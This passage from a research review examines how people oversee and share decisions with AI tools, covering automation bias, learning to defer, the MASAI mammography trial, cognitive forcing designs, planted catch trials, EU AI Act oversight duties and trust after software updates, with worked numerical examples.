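During the first 40 minutes with automation, all the groups missed most of its failures. After ten minutes of manual control, both groups that had taken over the gauges detected significantly more failures than before. This benefit lasted beyond the manual period, so it didn't come only from people watching gauges they were controlling at the time.

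The experiment lasted 90 minutes, so it cannot show whether one period of manual control would help for a week. It also does not show why the method worked. Taking over the gauges may have reminded people what a fault looked like, or broken their habit of ignoring the gauges. Regular practice might also slow the loss of skill that comes with automation.

If the person is worse at the task than the machine, these benefits come with more errors on the cases she handles herself. Suppose a machine makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases and the person watching it misses two-thirds of them, or about 6.7. If she instead handles 100 of the cases herself, and this makes her alert enough to miss only a fifth of the machine's errors on the other 900, she misses 1.8.

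If she makes mistakes in 2 per cent of the cases she handles, the total is 1.8 + 2 = 3.8, and the arrangement works well. If she makes mistakes in 5 per cent, the total is 6.8, and her alertness has gained nothing. This supports the condition in the 2019 proposal that control should pass back and forth only when person and machine are about equally good, with the machine perhaps slightly better.

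The condition is awkward because people need more practice as a machine improves, but have less reason to do the task themselves. Where a mistake could kill someone, the obvious answer is for them to practise on a simulator or on past cases with known answers.

### Sending each case to whoever is likely to do better

A decision that comes down to a single question, such as whether a red patch is cancer, can't easily be divided between software and a urologist. But a hospital can still divide the cases, letting the software decide about some patches and the urologist about others.

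Computer scientists call one version of this "learning to defer". Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) developed it in *Predict Responsibly*. Earlier systems could already decline to answer when they were unsure. A system that learns to defer also takes into account how well the person who receives the case is likely to do. The rule is to let the AI decide when

expected loss if the AI decides < expected loss if the person decides

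and to pass the case to the person otherwise. An AI that is unsure should keep a case if the person is likely to do even worse.

Loss depends on how serious the errors are as well as how many there are. Suppose that in 100 patches of a certain kind, the software would miss 2 cancers and order 10 needless biopsies, while the urologist would miss 4 cancers and order 2 needless biopsies. The software would make twice as many errors. But if a missed cancer counts as 100 units of loss and a needless biopsy as 10, the software's loss is 2 × 100 + 10 × 10 = 300 and the urologist's is 4 × 100 + 2 × 10 = 420, so on these figures the software should decide.

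If all errors are equally bad, the rule simply picks whoever is more accurate on that kind of case. Suppose the AI is right on 95 per cent of routine cases, which make up 60 per cent of the total, and on 70 per cent of the others. The person is right on 85 per cent of both. Then

AI alone: 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 70% = 85%

person alone: 85%

correct routing: 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 85% = 91%

Routing raises accuracy by 6 percentage points because the AI no longer decides the cases it is bad at, although neither the person nor the AI has improved. The person also has 60 per cent fewer cases, which may matter more to a busy clinic than the gain in accuracy.

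The gain depends on sorting the cases correctly. Sending a routine case to the person costs 10 points of accuracy on that case, and sending one of the others to the AI costs 15. If a share e of each kind goes to the wrong place, overall accuracy is

91% − e × (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 15) = 91% − 12e

with e × 12 in percentage points.

| Share of cases sent to the wrong place | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
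| None | 91% |
| 10% | 89.8% |
| 25% | 88% |
| 50% | 85% |
| All | 79% |

Sorting does not have to be perfect to help, since a system that misplaces a quarter of the cases still keeps half of the gain. If it misplaces half of them, the sorting is no better than tossing a coin, and the team performs no better than its members did alone.

The gain can disappear even when the sorting is perfect. If the person's accuracy on the difficult cases fell from 85 to 70 per cent, the team would again score 85 per cent. That could happen if she lost skill without routine cases to practise on, or got tired from a day of only difficult cases. Designers estimate her accuracy from her results on an ordinary mix of cases, but the routing changes that mix.

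Software that divides the work with a urologist also needs a record of her decisions on past cases with known answers. A hospital has few such records for any one urologist, and even fewer for rare conditions. Pooling the records of all its urologists would help, but the software would then assign cases based on how the average urologist performs, and the one on duty may perform very differently.

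Routing has a lower maximum accuracy than advice. In the example, suppose that the person and the AI both look at every case and make their errors independently. At least one of them would be right on 99.25 per cent of the routine cases and 95.5 per cent of the others. An ideal user of advice, who always knew which of them to believe, would therefore score nearly 98 per cent overall, while perfect routing cannot exceed 91 per cent. Under routing, the person cannot correct the AI on the cases it keeps. Routing does better only if real people fall far short of the ideal user of advice.

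### Radiologists with AI predictions

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had professional radiologists assess chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's predictions and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The history, which the AI did not have, improved their assessments. The AI's predictions did not improve them on average. They helped when the AI was confident and did harm when it was uncertain.

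The researchers compared the radiologists with an ideal decision maker who had the same information, and found that the radiologists made two mistakes. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, as people in the advice experiments usually did. They also treated the prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had read.

This second mistake can make people far too confident. Suppose that half of all patients have a condition, and that the radiologist and the AI are each right 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent and they agree, the chance that they are right is

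(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 94%

But if the same shadows mislead both of them every time, their agreement adds nothing, and the chance is still 80 per cent. A radiologist who assumes their errors are independent will feel almost certain when she should still have some doubt.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated that, unless the mistakes could be corrected, the best way to use these radiologists and this AI was to give almost every case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who could not see its prediction. This is the strongest evidence that dividing the work can beat giving advice, since it concerns professionals doing something close to their real job. But the researchers calculated the result from the radiologists' behavior in the experiment and did not try the policy in a hospital, so no radiologist had to spend a day reading only the cases left over from the AI.

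### Who should sort the cases?

The simplest way to divide the cases is to let the person choose which ones to hand over. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) found in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* that people do this badly. Their participants classified images, as did an AI that was better at the task. In some conditions participants could delegate images to the AI, and in others the AI delegated images to them.

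The team did better than the AI alone when the AI delegated images to people, even when those people were not very good at the task. People gained nothing when they did the delegating.

Dislike of algorithms did not explain the difference. The participants seemed glad of the help, and they sensibly kept the images they thought they could manage. But like the overconfident participants in the logic experiments, they misjudged their own ability, so they made poor decisions about which images to keep.

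The result suggests that software should do the sorting, although it comes from a task in which people get little feedback on their performance. A urologist who receives a laboratory report on every biopsy may know her weaknesses better than they do. She also learns things that are missing from the software's data, such as a patient's recent treatment, so a hospital would want her to be able to take such cases herself.

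The software's confident errors are more dangerous when it decides which cases go to the urologist, because it will keep those cases and no person will look at them. When the software only gives advice, the urologist has a chance to disagree.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The largest practical test of a similar approach is MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the trial, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the scores and, for the riskier mammograms, the AI's marks on suspicious areas.

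The AI divided the work cautiously, choosing which cases got a second reader but never deciding a case itself. It also gave advice. The trial tested both together, so it cannot show how much each contributed to the result.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results for nearly 106,000 women. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and either before the next screening is due or within two years. The counts in the table come from NDTV's *AI-Supported Mammography More Effective Than Standard Screenings For Breast Cancer*.

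| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists in the AI group had 44.2 per cent less reading to do, without missing noticeably more cancers or raising more false alarms. This is a very good result for a health service short of radiologists.

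The trial does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers by 12 per cent, although news reports said it did. The researchers set out to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20 per cent higher than without it, and they succeeded. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports an absolute difference of 0.21 per 1,000 women, with a range that includes zero.

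The improvement in detection is more certain, but its value is harder to judge. An interim analysis of the first 80,000 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that this difference was just short of statistical significance. With all the women included, the figures were 6.4 and 5.0, a clear difference.

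Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. The two numbers should have been closer if every extra cancer would otherwise have appeared within two years. Some of the extra cancers may be ones that the next screening would have caught, in which case the women gained by starting treatment sooner. Others may be cancers that would never have caused harm. Longer follow-up could help to tell these apart.

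The trial also had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it cannot show that the combination outperformed both the AI alone and the radiologists alone. Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer because it also assessed AI alone. As *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports, one radiologist with AI found about 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists did, and AI alone found about 2 per cent fewer. Both results met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists. The difference between them is small, and a health service would also have to count the false alarms before deciding how much the remaining radiologist adds.

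MASAI used one AI system, one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists, as The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* points out. Inexperienced radiologists did very badly in the mammography experiment when the AI's suggestion was wrong, so experience may matter a great deal. Jessie Gommers, the first author, said the results do not support replacing staff with AI. A full cost analysis was still under way when the trial reported.

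### What people want from an AI partner

People may refuse to work with a system that divides the work efficiently but leaves them little to do. In *Human–AI collaboration: trade-offs between performance and preferences*, Mayer, Karny and colleagues (2026) tested this with a computer game in which a person and an AI agent collected moving targets for a shared score. The targets had different point values, and each could be caught only once.

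The researchers built five agents. One went after the most valuable targets, even if the person was already heading for them. Another planned the same way but left alone any target the person was pursuing or would pass on the way. The other three also left those targets alone, but one kept to the opposite half of the screen, one slowed down to the person's pace, and one went for the least valuable targets.

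Each of the 287 participants in the first experiment played with two of the agents and chose between them. The agent that ignored the participants was chosen only 22 per cent of the time, and the one that left their targets alone was chosen 64 per cent of the time. Yet the two produced similar team scores. The agent that left its partners' targets alone caught fewer points itself, but its partners caught more.

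People preferred agents whose scores were close to their own, and they disliked scoring lower than the agent more than scoring higher. Neither the person's score nor the agent's alone did much to predict which agent people chose. When targets were scarce, people also avoided agents that took the targets they were after, and their favourite was the agent that went for the least valuable targets and left them the best ones.

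Mayer and colleagues then ran a smaller experiment with 93 people, who could earn a $2 bonus if their team scored well. The agent that ignored people became slightly more popular, at 31 per cent, but the one that left their targets alone rose to 74 per cent. The bonus seems to have moved people towards an agent that was effective and considerate, although $2 is a weak test of what they would do if a job or a patient depended on the score.

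The task also let the person and the agent catch targets side by side without having to agree on an answer. A urologist who shares cases with software may care less about her share of the total than about whether her cases are interesting or whether she can take one back. Still, the experiment suggests that a hospital does not always have to choose between the division of work that performs best and the one its staff will accept. The considerate agent differed from the selfish one only in that it took account of what the person was about to do and avoided getting in the way.

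## Can training, accountability or legal duties keep people vigilant?

Dividing the work seldom removes the need for checking. In the Swedish screening trial, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. Employers and lawmakers therefore also try to make people check more carefully. Several of their measures reduce one kind of mistake but not another, and there is little evidence on how long the improvement lasts.

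### Accountability

A person who expects to justify a decision has a reason to look for evidence before making it. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether this expectation reduces automation bias. Participants who had to account for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* warned that this result was not conclusive.

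Accountability might work by stopping people from treating the aid as responsible for the task. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on five studies, includes results for 39 students who had an automated aid in a flight simulation. Those who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of omission (a correlation of 0.44) and commission (0.66).

By contrast, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation bias* that holding professional pilots accountable made no significant difference to how they performed in simulated flights. Pilots may already feel fully responsible for a flight, which would leave experimenters little to add.

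*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But conscientious people may both feel accountable and check more, so an employer who demands accountability may not get the same result.

Accountability can also make decisions worse if it covers only one kind of error. Suppose, as before, that a missed cancer counts as 100 units of harm and a needless biopsy as 10. If a hospital blames its urologists only for missed cancers, a urologist might biopsy every patch with even a 1 per cent chance of being cancer. For every 100 such patches, she would prevent 100 units of harm on average and cause 990. The hospital could avoid this by asking her to explain how she reached her decisions, including those that turned out well.

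### Warnings and experience of failure

The 2010 review concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. A study in Skitka's report suggests that a warning can at least reduce it. In this study, 144 students worked alone or in pairs on the flight simulation, with an aid that failed to announce six events and gave six false instructions.

Some students learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and others learned that they had to. A third group also learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them.

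| What the students learned | False instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid | 3.84 |
| They must check the aid | 3.31 |
| They must check the aid, and people tend to make these two kinds of error | 2.59 |

The students who learned about the errors did significantly better than either of the other groups, but they still followed 43 per cent of the false instructions. The warning did not reduce errors of omission. This may be because a false instruction reminds people of the warning when they need it, while an event the aid misses does not.

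Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions had no effect on either kind of error. Neither did adding a second crew member, who shared responsibility for watching the gauges while working through multiplication problems. A hospital that adds a second person to watch the same screen may therefore gain less than it expects.

Experiencing a failure may reduce errors of omission, even though warnings don't. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated plant with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced the aid missing faults, while the others only learned that it might fail. Those who had experienced the misses relied less on the alarms and made fewer errors of omission. But they trusted the aid's diagnoses as much as the others did and made as many errors of commission.

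People seem to have learned only about the particular failure they met, not that the aid could fail in other ways. A training course should therefore include each kind of failure that matters. For the bladder software, that would mean showing examinations where it misses a tumour and others where it outlines a harmless scar. The experiment was small, so this conclusion needs a larger test.

People also have to notice an AI's failure before they can learn from it. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 online participants check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The first three figures were either all correct or all incorrect, but this made no meaningful difference to how people handled the next seven.

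Participants apparently got no feedback on their answers, so many may not have noticed the early errors. Across the task, they caught 82 per cent of errors such as two confused digits, but only 31 per cent of those they needed to understand the reporting rules to spot.

Showing people a system's failures risks making them stop using a good system. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, found that failures affected people more strongly than good experiences did, which fits Dietvorst's finding that forecasters abandoned a model after watching it err. Abandoning the aid would have worsened performance in Skitka's simulation. In another of her studies, students with an imperfect aid responded correctly to 88.7 of 100 events on average, compared with 83.7 for students without one.

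### Why briefings may not be enough

The 2019 proposal for dividing decisions between people and machines expressed doubt that briefings could make it safe to give someone a job that is only monitoring. It attributed complacency to deep-seated habits of attention. People's minds wander when they have little to do, so someone who knows all about automation bias can still be thinking of something else when the system fails.

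It raised the same doubt about a Wisconsin Supreme Court rule. Judges who use COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, must receive a list of warnings about it. A judge who is tired after a day of hearings may still find it easiest to accept a score that looks objective.

Hanhart and Zohar (2026), in *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, agree that general advice is weak, citing a decade of studies in which teaching doctors about cognitive biases did not reliably improve their diagnoses. But they think doctors can learn how a particular system fails. They compare an algorithm to a drug, since a doctor need not know how to make a drug but must know when not to prescribe it.

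Hanhart and Zohar cite an experiment as evidence that doctors lack this knowledge. Clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they used a systematically biased model, and two-thirds of the clinicians did not know that a model could be biased in that way. This shows a gap in their knowledge, but not that a course would have prevented the errors.

The approach is still more promising than a general warning because it tells people where to look. A urologist who learns that the software often overlooks tumours in recently treated bladders can examine those bladders more closely, whereas "beware of automation bias" doesn't tell her what to check. The advice will go out of date when the developer changes the software, so the hospital would have to repeat the training.

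### Thinking before seeing the answer

Designers can also make it harder to accept an AI's answer without thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, called this "cognitive forcing". In their experiment with 199 people, some participants had to answer before they saw the AI's advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Others saw the advice immediately, with an explanation or a statement of uncertainty.

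People accepted wrong advice less often with the cognitive forcing designs than with the simpler displays, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so these designs may be least helpful to people who are least inclined to check an answer.

A wait slows the work even when the advice is right. Waiting 30 seconds on each of 1,000 cases would add more than eight hours. A hospital could reduce the delay by adding the wait only when the software's confidence is low, but this would not help with errors the software makes when its confidence is high.

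Answering before seeing an AI's assessment does not always improve accuracy. Hanhart and Zohar describe a randomised experiment in which clinicians diagnosed written cases with help from a language model. These clinicians did better than clinicians with conventional resources whether the model gave its assessment before or after theirs, and the order made little difference to overall accuracy.

This is consistent with the earlier experiment, which measured how often people accepted wrong advice. People who commit to an answer may reject more advice, both right and wrong, which would leave their accuracy about the same.

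Asking for the person's answer first also gives the hospital the record it needs to measure appropriate reliance. It makes agreement between the urologist and the software more informative, because she formed her opinion before seeing the software's outline. Hanhart and Zohar recommend this order for trainees, who otherwise might never learn to read an image unaided, though they accept that it won't suit emergencies.

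### Making disagreement more work

Some organisations ask people to supply the right answer whenever they reject the AI's. This makes rejecting an answer more work than accepting it, even though it might seem to encourage care. Beck and colleagues tested the effect by requiring half their participants to type in the correct emissions figure whenever they marked the AI's figure as wrong.

These participants marked fewer figures as wrong, so they missed more of the AI's errors but also rejected fewer of its correct answers. Their accuracy was 68 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for the others, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and time on the task. The requirement seems to have made people more reluctant to disagree with the AI without making them better at judging when to do so.

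Whether that is good depends on which error does more harm. If a urologist has to write a reason for dismissing an outline but can accept it with one click, she will probably take more biopsies, some of them unnecessary. She may also report fewer cancers if she has to write a reason for adding a tumour that the software missed. A hospital that wants reasons could ask for them on a random sample of all decisions, so that agreeing and disagreeing with the software take the same effort.

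In their emissions study, Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants an extra 75 pence if they finished among the most accurate 10 per cent, but accuracy did not improve. In the maze experiment, however, paying people for each correct answer reduced over-reliance. The two results may not conflict, because the emissions bonus was small and most people could not win it. People who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more of its correct answers.

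AI agents carry out a series of actions for a user, so people have more points at which to intervene. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested language-model agents on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a plan, then carried it out step by step in a simulation. The 248 participants could take part in planning and execution to different degrees.

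Taking part helped people fix poor plans and execution errors, but it did not help them judge when to trust the result, perhaps because a wrong plan could look plausible. It also took a lot of mental effort and made people less confident in their decisions, and in some tasks users made the plan worse. Requiring approval at every step could therefore tire people before they reach the step that matters. For a flight booking, it may be better to ask them to approve only the dates and the payment.

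### Planted errors

Airports can test screeners' vigilance during ordinary work through threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener responds as she would to a real threat, then sees a message that the image was artificial. She also sees a message if she misses it.

Planted threats make a rare target more common and give screeners immediate feedback. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found in 2005 that people doing a visual search missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did.

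Catch trials apply the same idea to automation, with an employer deliberately making the system fail now and then to see whether the person notices. Suppose a urologist reviews 1,000 recorded bladder examinations, and software overlooks tumours in 10 of them. The hospital adds 20 recordings that contain a known tumour and turns off the software's outlines around those tumours. The urologist now sees 30 overlooked tumours in 1,020 recordings, so the software seems to fail in 2.9 per cent of cases instead of 1 per cent.

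This could lead her to check more than the real error rate warrants. The apparent rate is now above the 2.5 per cent at which checking became worthwhile in the earlier example, but the real rate is still well below it. Planted errors make more sense where a rare error, such as missing a bomb, does enormous harm.

Planted errors also make careful work cheaper to reward. In the earlier example, an employer who could pay only for cases without a known failure had to offer 250 units per case at an error rate of 1 per cent. At an apparent rate of 2.9 per cent, the payment falls to

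2 / (0.029 × 0.8) = about 86 units

because checking now makes a bigger difference to her chance of being paid.

The 2019 proposal described catch trials as promising, on the grounds that planted errors secretly make a system less reliable. In the flight simulator, people were more alert when reliability varied but not clearly more alert when it was consistently low, which suggests that this explanation is incomplete. Planted errors may therefore work better if they come at irregular intervals than if they only raise the average error rate.

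There is little good evidence that the benefit lasts. Airport scores are hard to interpret because screeners may learn to recognise the set of artificial images. If they do, a rising score would overstate how well they find real threats, and airport staff rarely discover the real threats that screeners miss.

Planted errors in medicine could also harm patients, for example if the software hides a real patient's tumour as a test and the correction doesn't appear. Old recordings with known answers avoid this danger, but a urologist who can tell them from real cases may be careful only during the test.

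### The duty in European law

Under Article 14 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, people who oversee high-risk AI systems must be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on them, which the article calls automation bias. The law classes many systems used in hiring and education as high-risk. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must also be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

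Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for many systems in August 2026, but a law that came into force that July postponed the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems the AI Act lists by use, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

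The experiments suggest that awareness alone will achieve only part of what the law intends. The students in Skitka's study who learned about automation bias followed fewer false instructions, but they missed as many unannounced events as the other students. A company that met the duty with a training video might see a similar result. The requirement that people be able to oversee a system effectively is more demanding, if regulators ask companies for evidence of that ability.

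The law goes further for systems that identify people at a distance, for example from camera footage. In most cases, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Skitka's pairs did no better than people working alone, but they shared one task and could rely on each other to watch. Separate confirmation removes that temptation if neither person knows the other's answer, though both can still be influenced by the system's answer, which they have seen.

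### Do oversight rules legitimise bad systems?

Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions that a machine makes alone. Others were stricter, such as a Washington State law that allows certain government uses of facial recognition only if people meaningfully review high-impact decisions.

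Green argues that most research suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them, such as catching an algorithm's mistakes. Green also argues that the promise of oversight makes a flawed algorithm seem acceptable. A government agency can then adopt it without fixing its problems, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error.

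Green opposes both letting algorithms make government decisions alone and banning them altogether. He proposes that an agency explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency could use the algorithm. He thinks an agency should not use an algorithm that violates people's rights, even with a person in charge.

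Imperfect oversight can still protect people, but how well it works depends on the conditions. In the mammography experiment, for example, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much more often than inexperienced ones. It also matters what evidence the radiologist can check. Hanhart and Zohar describe a study by Lebovitz and colleagues of three radiology departments. Radiologists who read chest scans could look through neighbouring slices and earlier images, and investigated when the AI disagreed with them. Those with only a single X-ray of a hand had little to investigate and tended to accept or dismiss the AI's answer without much thought.

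Both arguments can be right, because oversight can catch some errors and also lead an agency to accept a worse algorithm. Suppose a benefits agency could use an algorithm that wrongly refuses 50 of every 1,000 claimants, with nobody checking its decisions. If caseworkers would catch a share c of such errors, adding them to a different algorithm does more harm than good when

wrong refusals × (1 − c) > 50

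With c at 20 per cent, the limit is 62.5 wrong refusals. If the promise of oversight leads the agency to accept an algorithm that wrongly refuses 80 people, caseworkers will correct 16 of those refusals and 64 people will still lose their benefits. If caseworkers catch half of the errors, the limit rises to 100. Green's conclusion therefore depends on how much oversight lowers an agency's standards and how many errors people miss, but experiments on individual decisions measure only the second.

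Institutions can become complacent too. A 2018 report by the AI Now Institute, a research group, described a risk assessment system that Washington, D.C. had used for 14 years before someone successfully challenged it in court. The report blamed this on a long-standing assumption that somebody had rigorously validated the system. This supports Green's demand for evidence before an agency adopts a system, but it also suggests one approval at the start is not enough.

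Planted cases could supply some of the evidence he asks for. Before relying on its urologists to catch the software's mistakes, a hospital could show them recordings in which the software had overlooked a known tumour. If they found 14 of 20, the best estimate of their catch rate would be 70 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48 to 85 per cent. The hospital would need a few hundred recordings for a precise estimate, and it should test the urologists at both the start and the end of a long clinic.

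## How does a human-AI team change over months and years?

A urologist who checks her tumour-detection software carefully in its first month may not do so in its second year. By then she has seen it succeed and fail many times, the developer has probably changed it, and she has had less practice at finding tumours without it. Most of the evidence on these changes comes from experiments lasting less than a day, but a few studies have followed people at work for several months.

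### How trust falls and recovers

Researchers often report that trust falls faster after an error than it rises after a success. In the speed-dating experiments, Ahn and colleagues found that trust dropped after advice that backfired and generally rose as participants watched the AI perform well. After a drop, participants' next estimate also tended to be less accurate. The researchers found these patterns by exploring the data, so the patterns need testing on new data.

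*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) tested how long a few bad errors damage users' trust in an AI. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and confidence level. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned whether they had won. The researchers invented the facts behind the questions so that nobody could look up the answers.

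For the control group, the AI was right 70 per cent of the time and was usually more confident when it was right. Another group saw the same kind of answers, except that the 11th to 15th were all wrong and had a confidence of 70 per cent or more. Afterwards this group bet about 5 cents per question, compared with 7 in the control group, and earned 4.0 cents per question instead of 5.2. Five right answers with low confidence reduced earnings slightly less, to 4.2 cents.

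The researchers then varied the number of confidently wrong answers:

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements up to question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2 cents | 6.4 cents | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 5.9 cents | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4 cents | 5.3 cents | 86% | 90% |
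| 7 | 5.5 cents | 5.5 cents | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6 cents | 5.8 cents | 72% | 84% |

After five or more errors, people's judgement recovered much more than their bets did. By the end, those who saw five errors were nearly as accurate as the control group but still bet about 1.5 cents less. Participants won or lost whatever they bet, so someone who is right 90 per cent of the time earns an average of 5.3 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 4.2 cents on a bet of 5.3 cents, and 5.4 cents on a bet of 6.8 cents. Betting less therefore cost them about a fifth of what they could have earned.

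The bets are an imperfect measure of trust in the AI. A participant who was sure an answer was wrong could bet 10 cents that it was wrong, so a low bet partly shows that she doubted her own ability to judge the system.

Distrust also spread from one kind of question to another. In a version with mathematics and trivia questions, the AI made its confident errors on only one kind, but bets fell on both, by 0.94 cents on that kind and 0.53 cents on the other. A urologist whose software is confidently wrong about a scar may therefore also doubt its assessments of red patches, even if those are good.

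These sessions took about seven minutes on average, so "lasting" here means over 45 questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that people often use real systems in bursts, and the time between bursts might weaken strong feelings of trust or mistrust. The experiment doesn't show whether participants would have bet more the next morning.

Simulations cannot show how a human-AI team changes over months and years. *When to Trust the Machine* (Hani, Margondai and colleagues, 2026) reports that trust fell three times faster after errors than it rose after successes, over 24 million decisions about automated driving by simulated drivers. But the researchers had set the drivers' average learning rate at 0.30 after errors and 0.10 after successes, so the threefold difference was an assumption of the model. They cite earlier experiments with people to support it.

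A model like this can still show what the asymmetry would lead to if it were real. Suppose trust runs from 0 to 1, each success closes a tenth of the remaining distance to 1, and each error removes three-tenths of the trust a person has. If the system is right in a share r of cases, average trust settles at

r / (r + 3(1 − r))

This comes to 0.44 for a system that is right 70 per cent of the time, 0.75 at 90 per cent, and 0.97 at 99 per cent. People who learned this way would permanently undertrust a mediocre system, but they would trust an excellent one about as much as it deserved, because it would rarely make errors that lowered their trust.

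### Updates that move the errors

People who use a system for long enough also learn where it fails. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), online workers played a game in which they inspected boxes for defects with an AI called Marvin. They could not tell by looking whether a box was defective, but they could see its colour, shape and size. Marvin's errors followed a pattern. For example, it might be wrong about every blue square.

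Accepting Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong. Players could also have a box tested, which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time, so a player who always accepted its answers would earn

0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents

on average, the same as one who tested every box. The only way to make money was to learn which boxes Marvin got wrong.

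Halfway through the 150 boxes, the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85 per cent of the time. For one group, the new version made no new errors. If the old one had been wrong about all blue squares, for example, the new one might be wrong only about small blue squares. This group did better after the update. For another group, the new version was wrong about boxes that the old one had got right. Although its AI was more accurate, this group did worse than people who had received no update, because players had to learn a new pattern of errors.

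The same thing could happen in the bladder clinic. Suppose the software makes 100 errors in 1,000 patients, all among the 200 who have recently had a treatment that inflames the bladder. The urologist has learned this, so she checks those 200 patients and catches 80 per cent of the errors. The developer then releases a version that makes only 60 errors, and she keeps checking the same patients.

| Version | Errors among the 200 patients she checks | Errors among the other 800 | Errors she misses |
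|---|---|---|---|
| Old software | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Update that errs in the same place | 60 | 0 | 12 |
| Update that errs in a new place | 10 | 50 | 52 |

The last update makes 40 per cent fewer errors, but more than twice as many get past her. An update that makes 60 errors leaves more uncaught than the old software did if more than 10 are among the patients she doesn't check.

The harm lasts until she learns the new pattern. Marvin's partners found out after every box whether it had been right, and their results eventually settled. A urologist may not hear about a missed tumour for months. If she checked a random one in 20 of the other 800 patients, she would do 40 extra checks and catch about two errors. Even two should alarm her if she had never found an error in those patients before.

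A developer can measure the problem before releasing an update. Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

A compatibility score of 1 means that the update makes no new errors. The researchers trained pairs of models to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital. They trained the first model in each pair on 200 past cases and the second on 5,000. The second model always performed better overall, but its compatibility score ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. In the worst pair, the second model made errors on 60 per cent of the cases that the first had got right. Most updates are smaller than this, so they may cause fewer new errors.

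Developers can raise the compatibility score by penalizing new errors during training. In these tests, raising it somewhat reduced accuracy only a little, but reaching a very high score could reduce accuracy a lot. Even without such a penalty, a developer could tell the hospital which kinds of patient the new version handles worse, so the urologist would know what to check from the first day.

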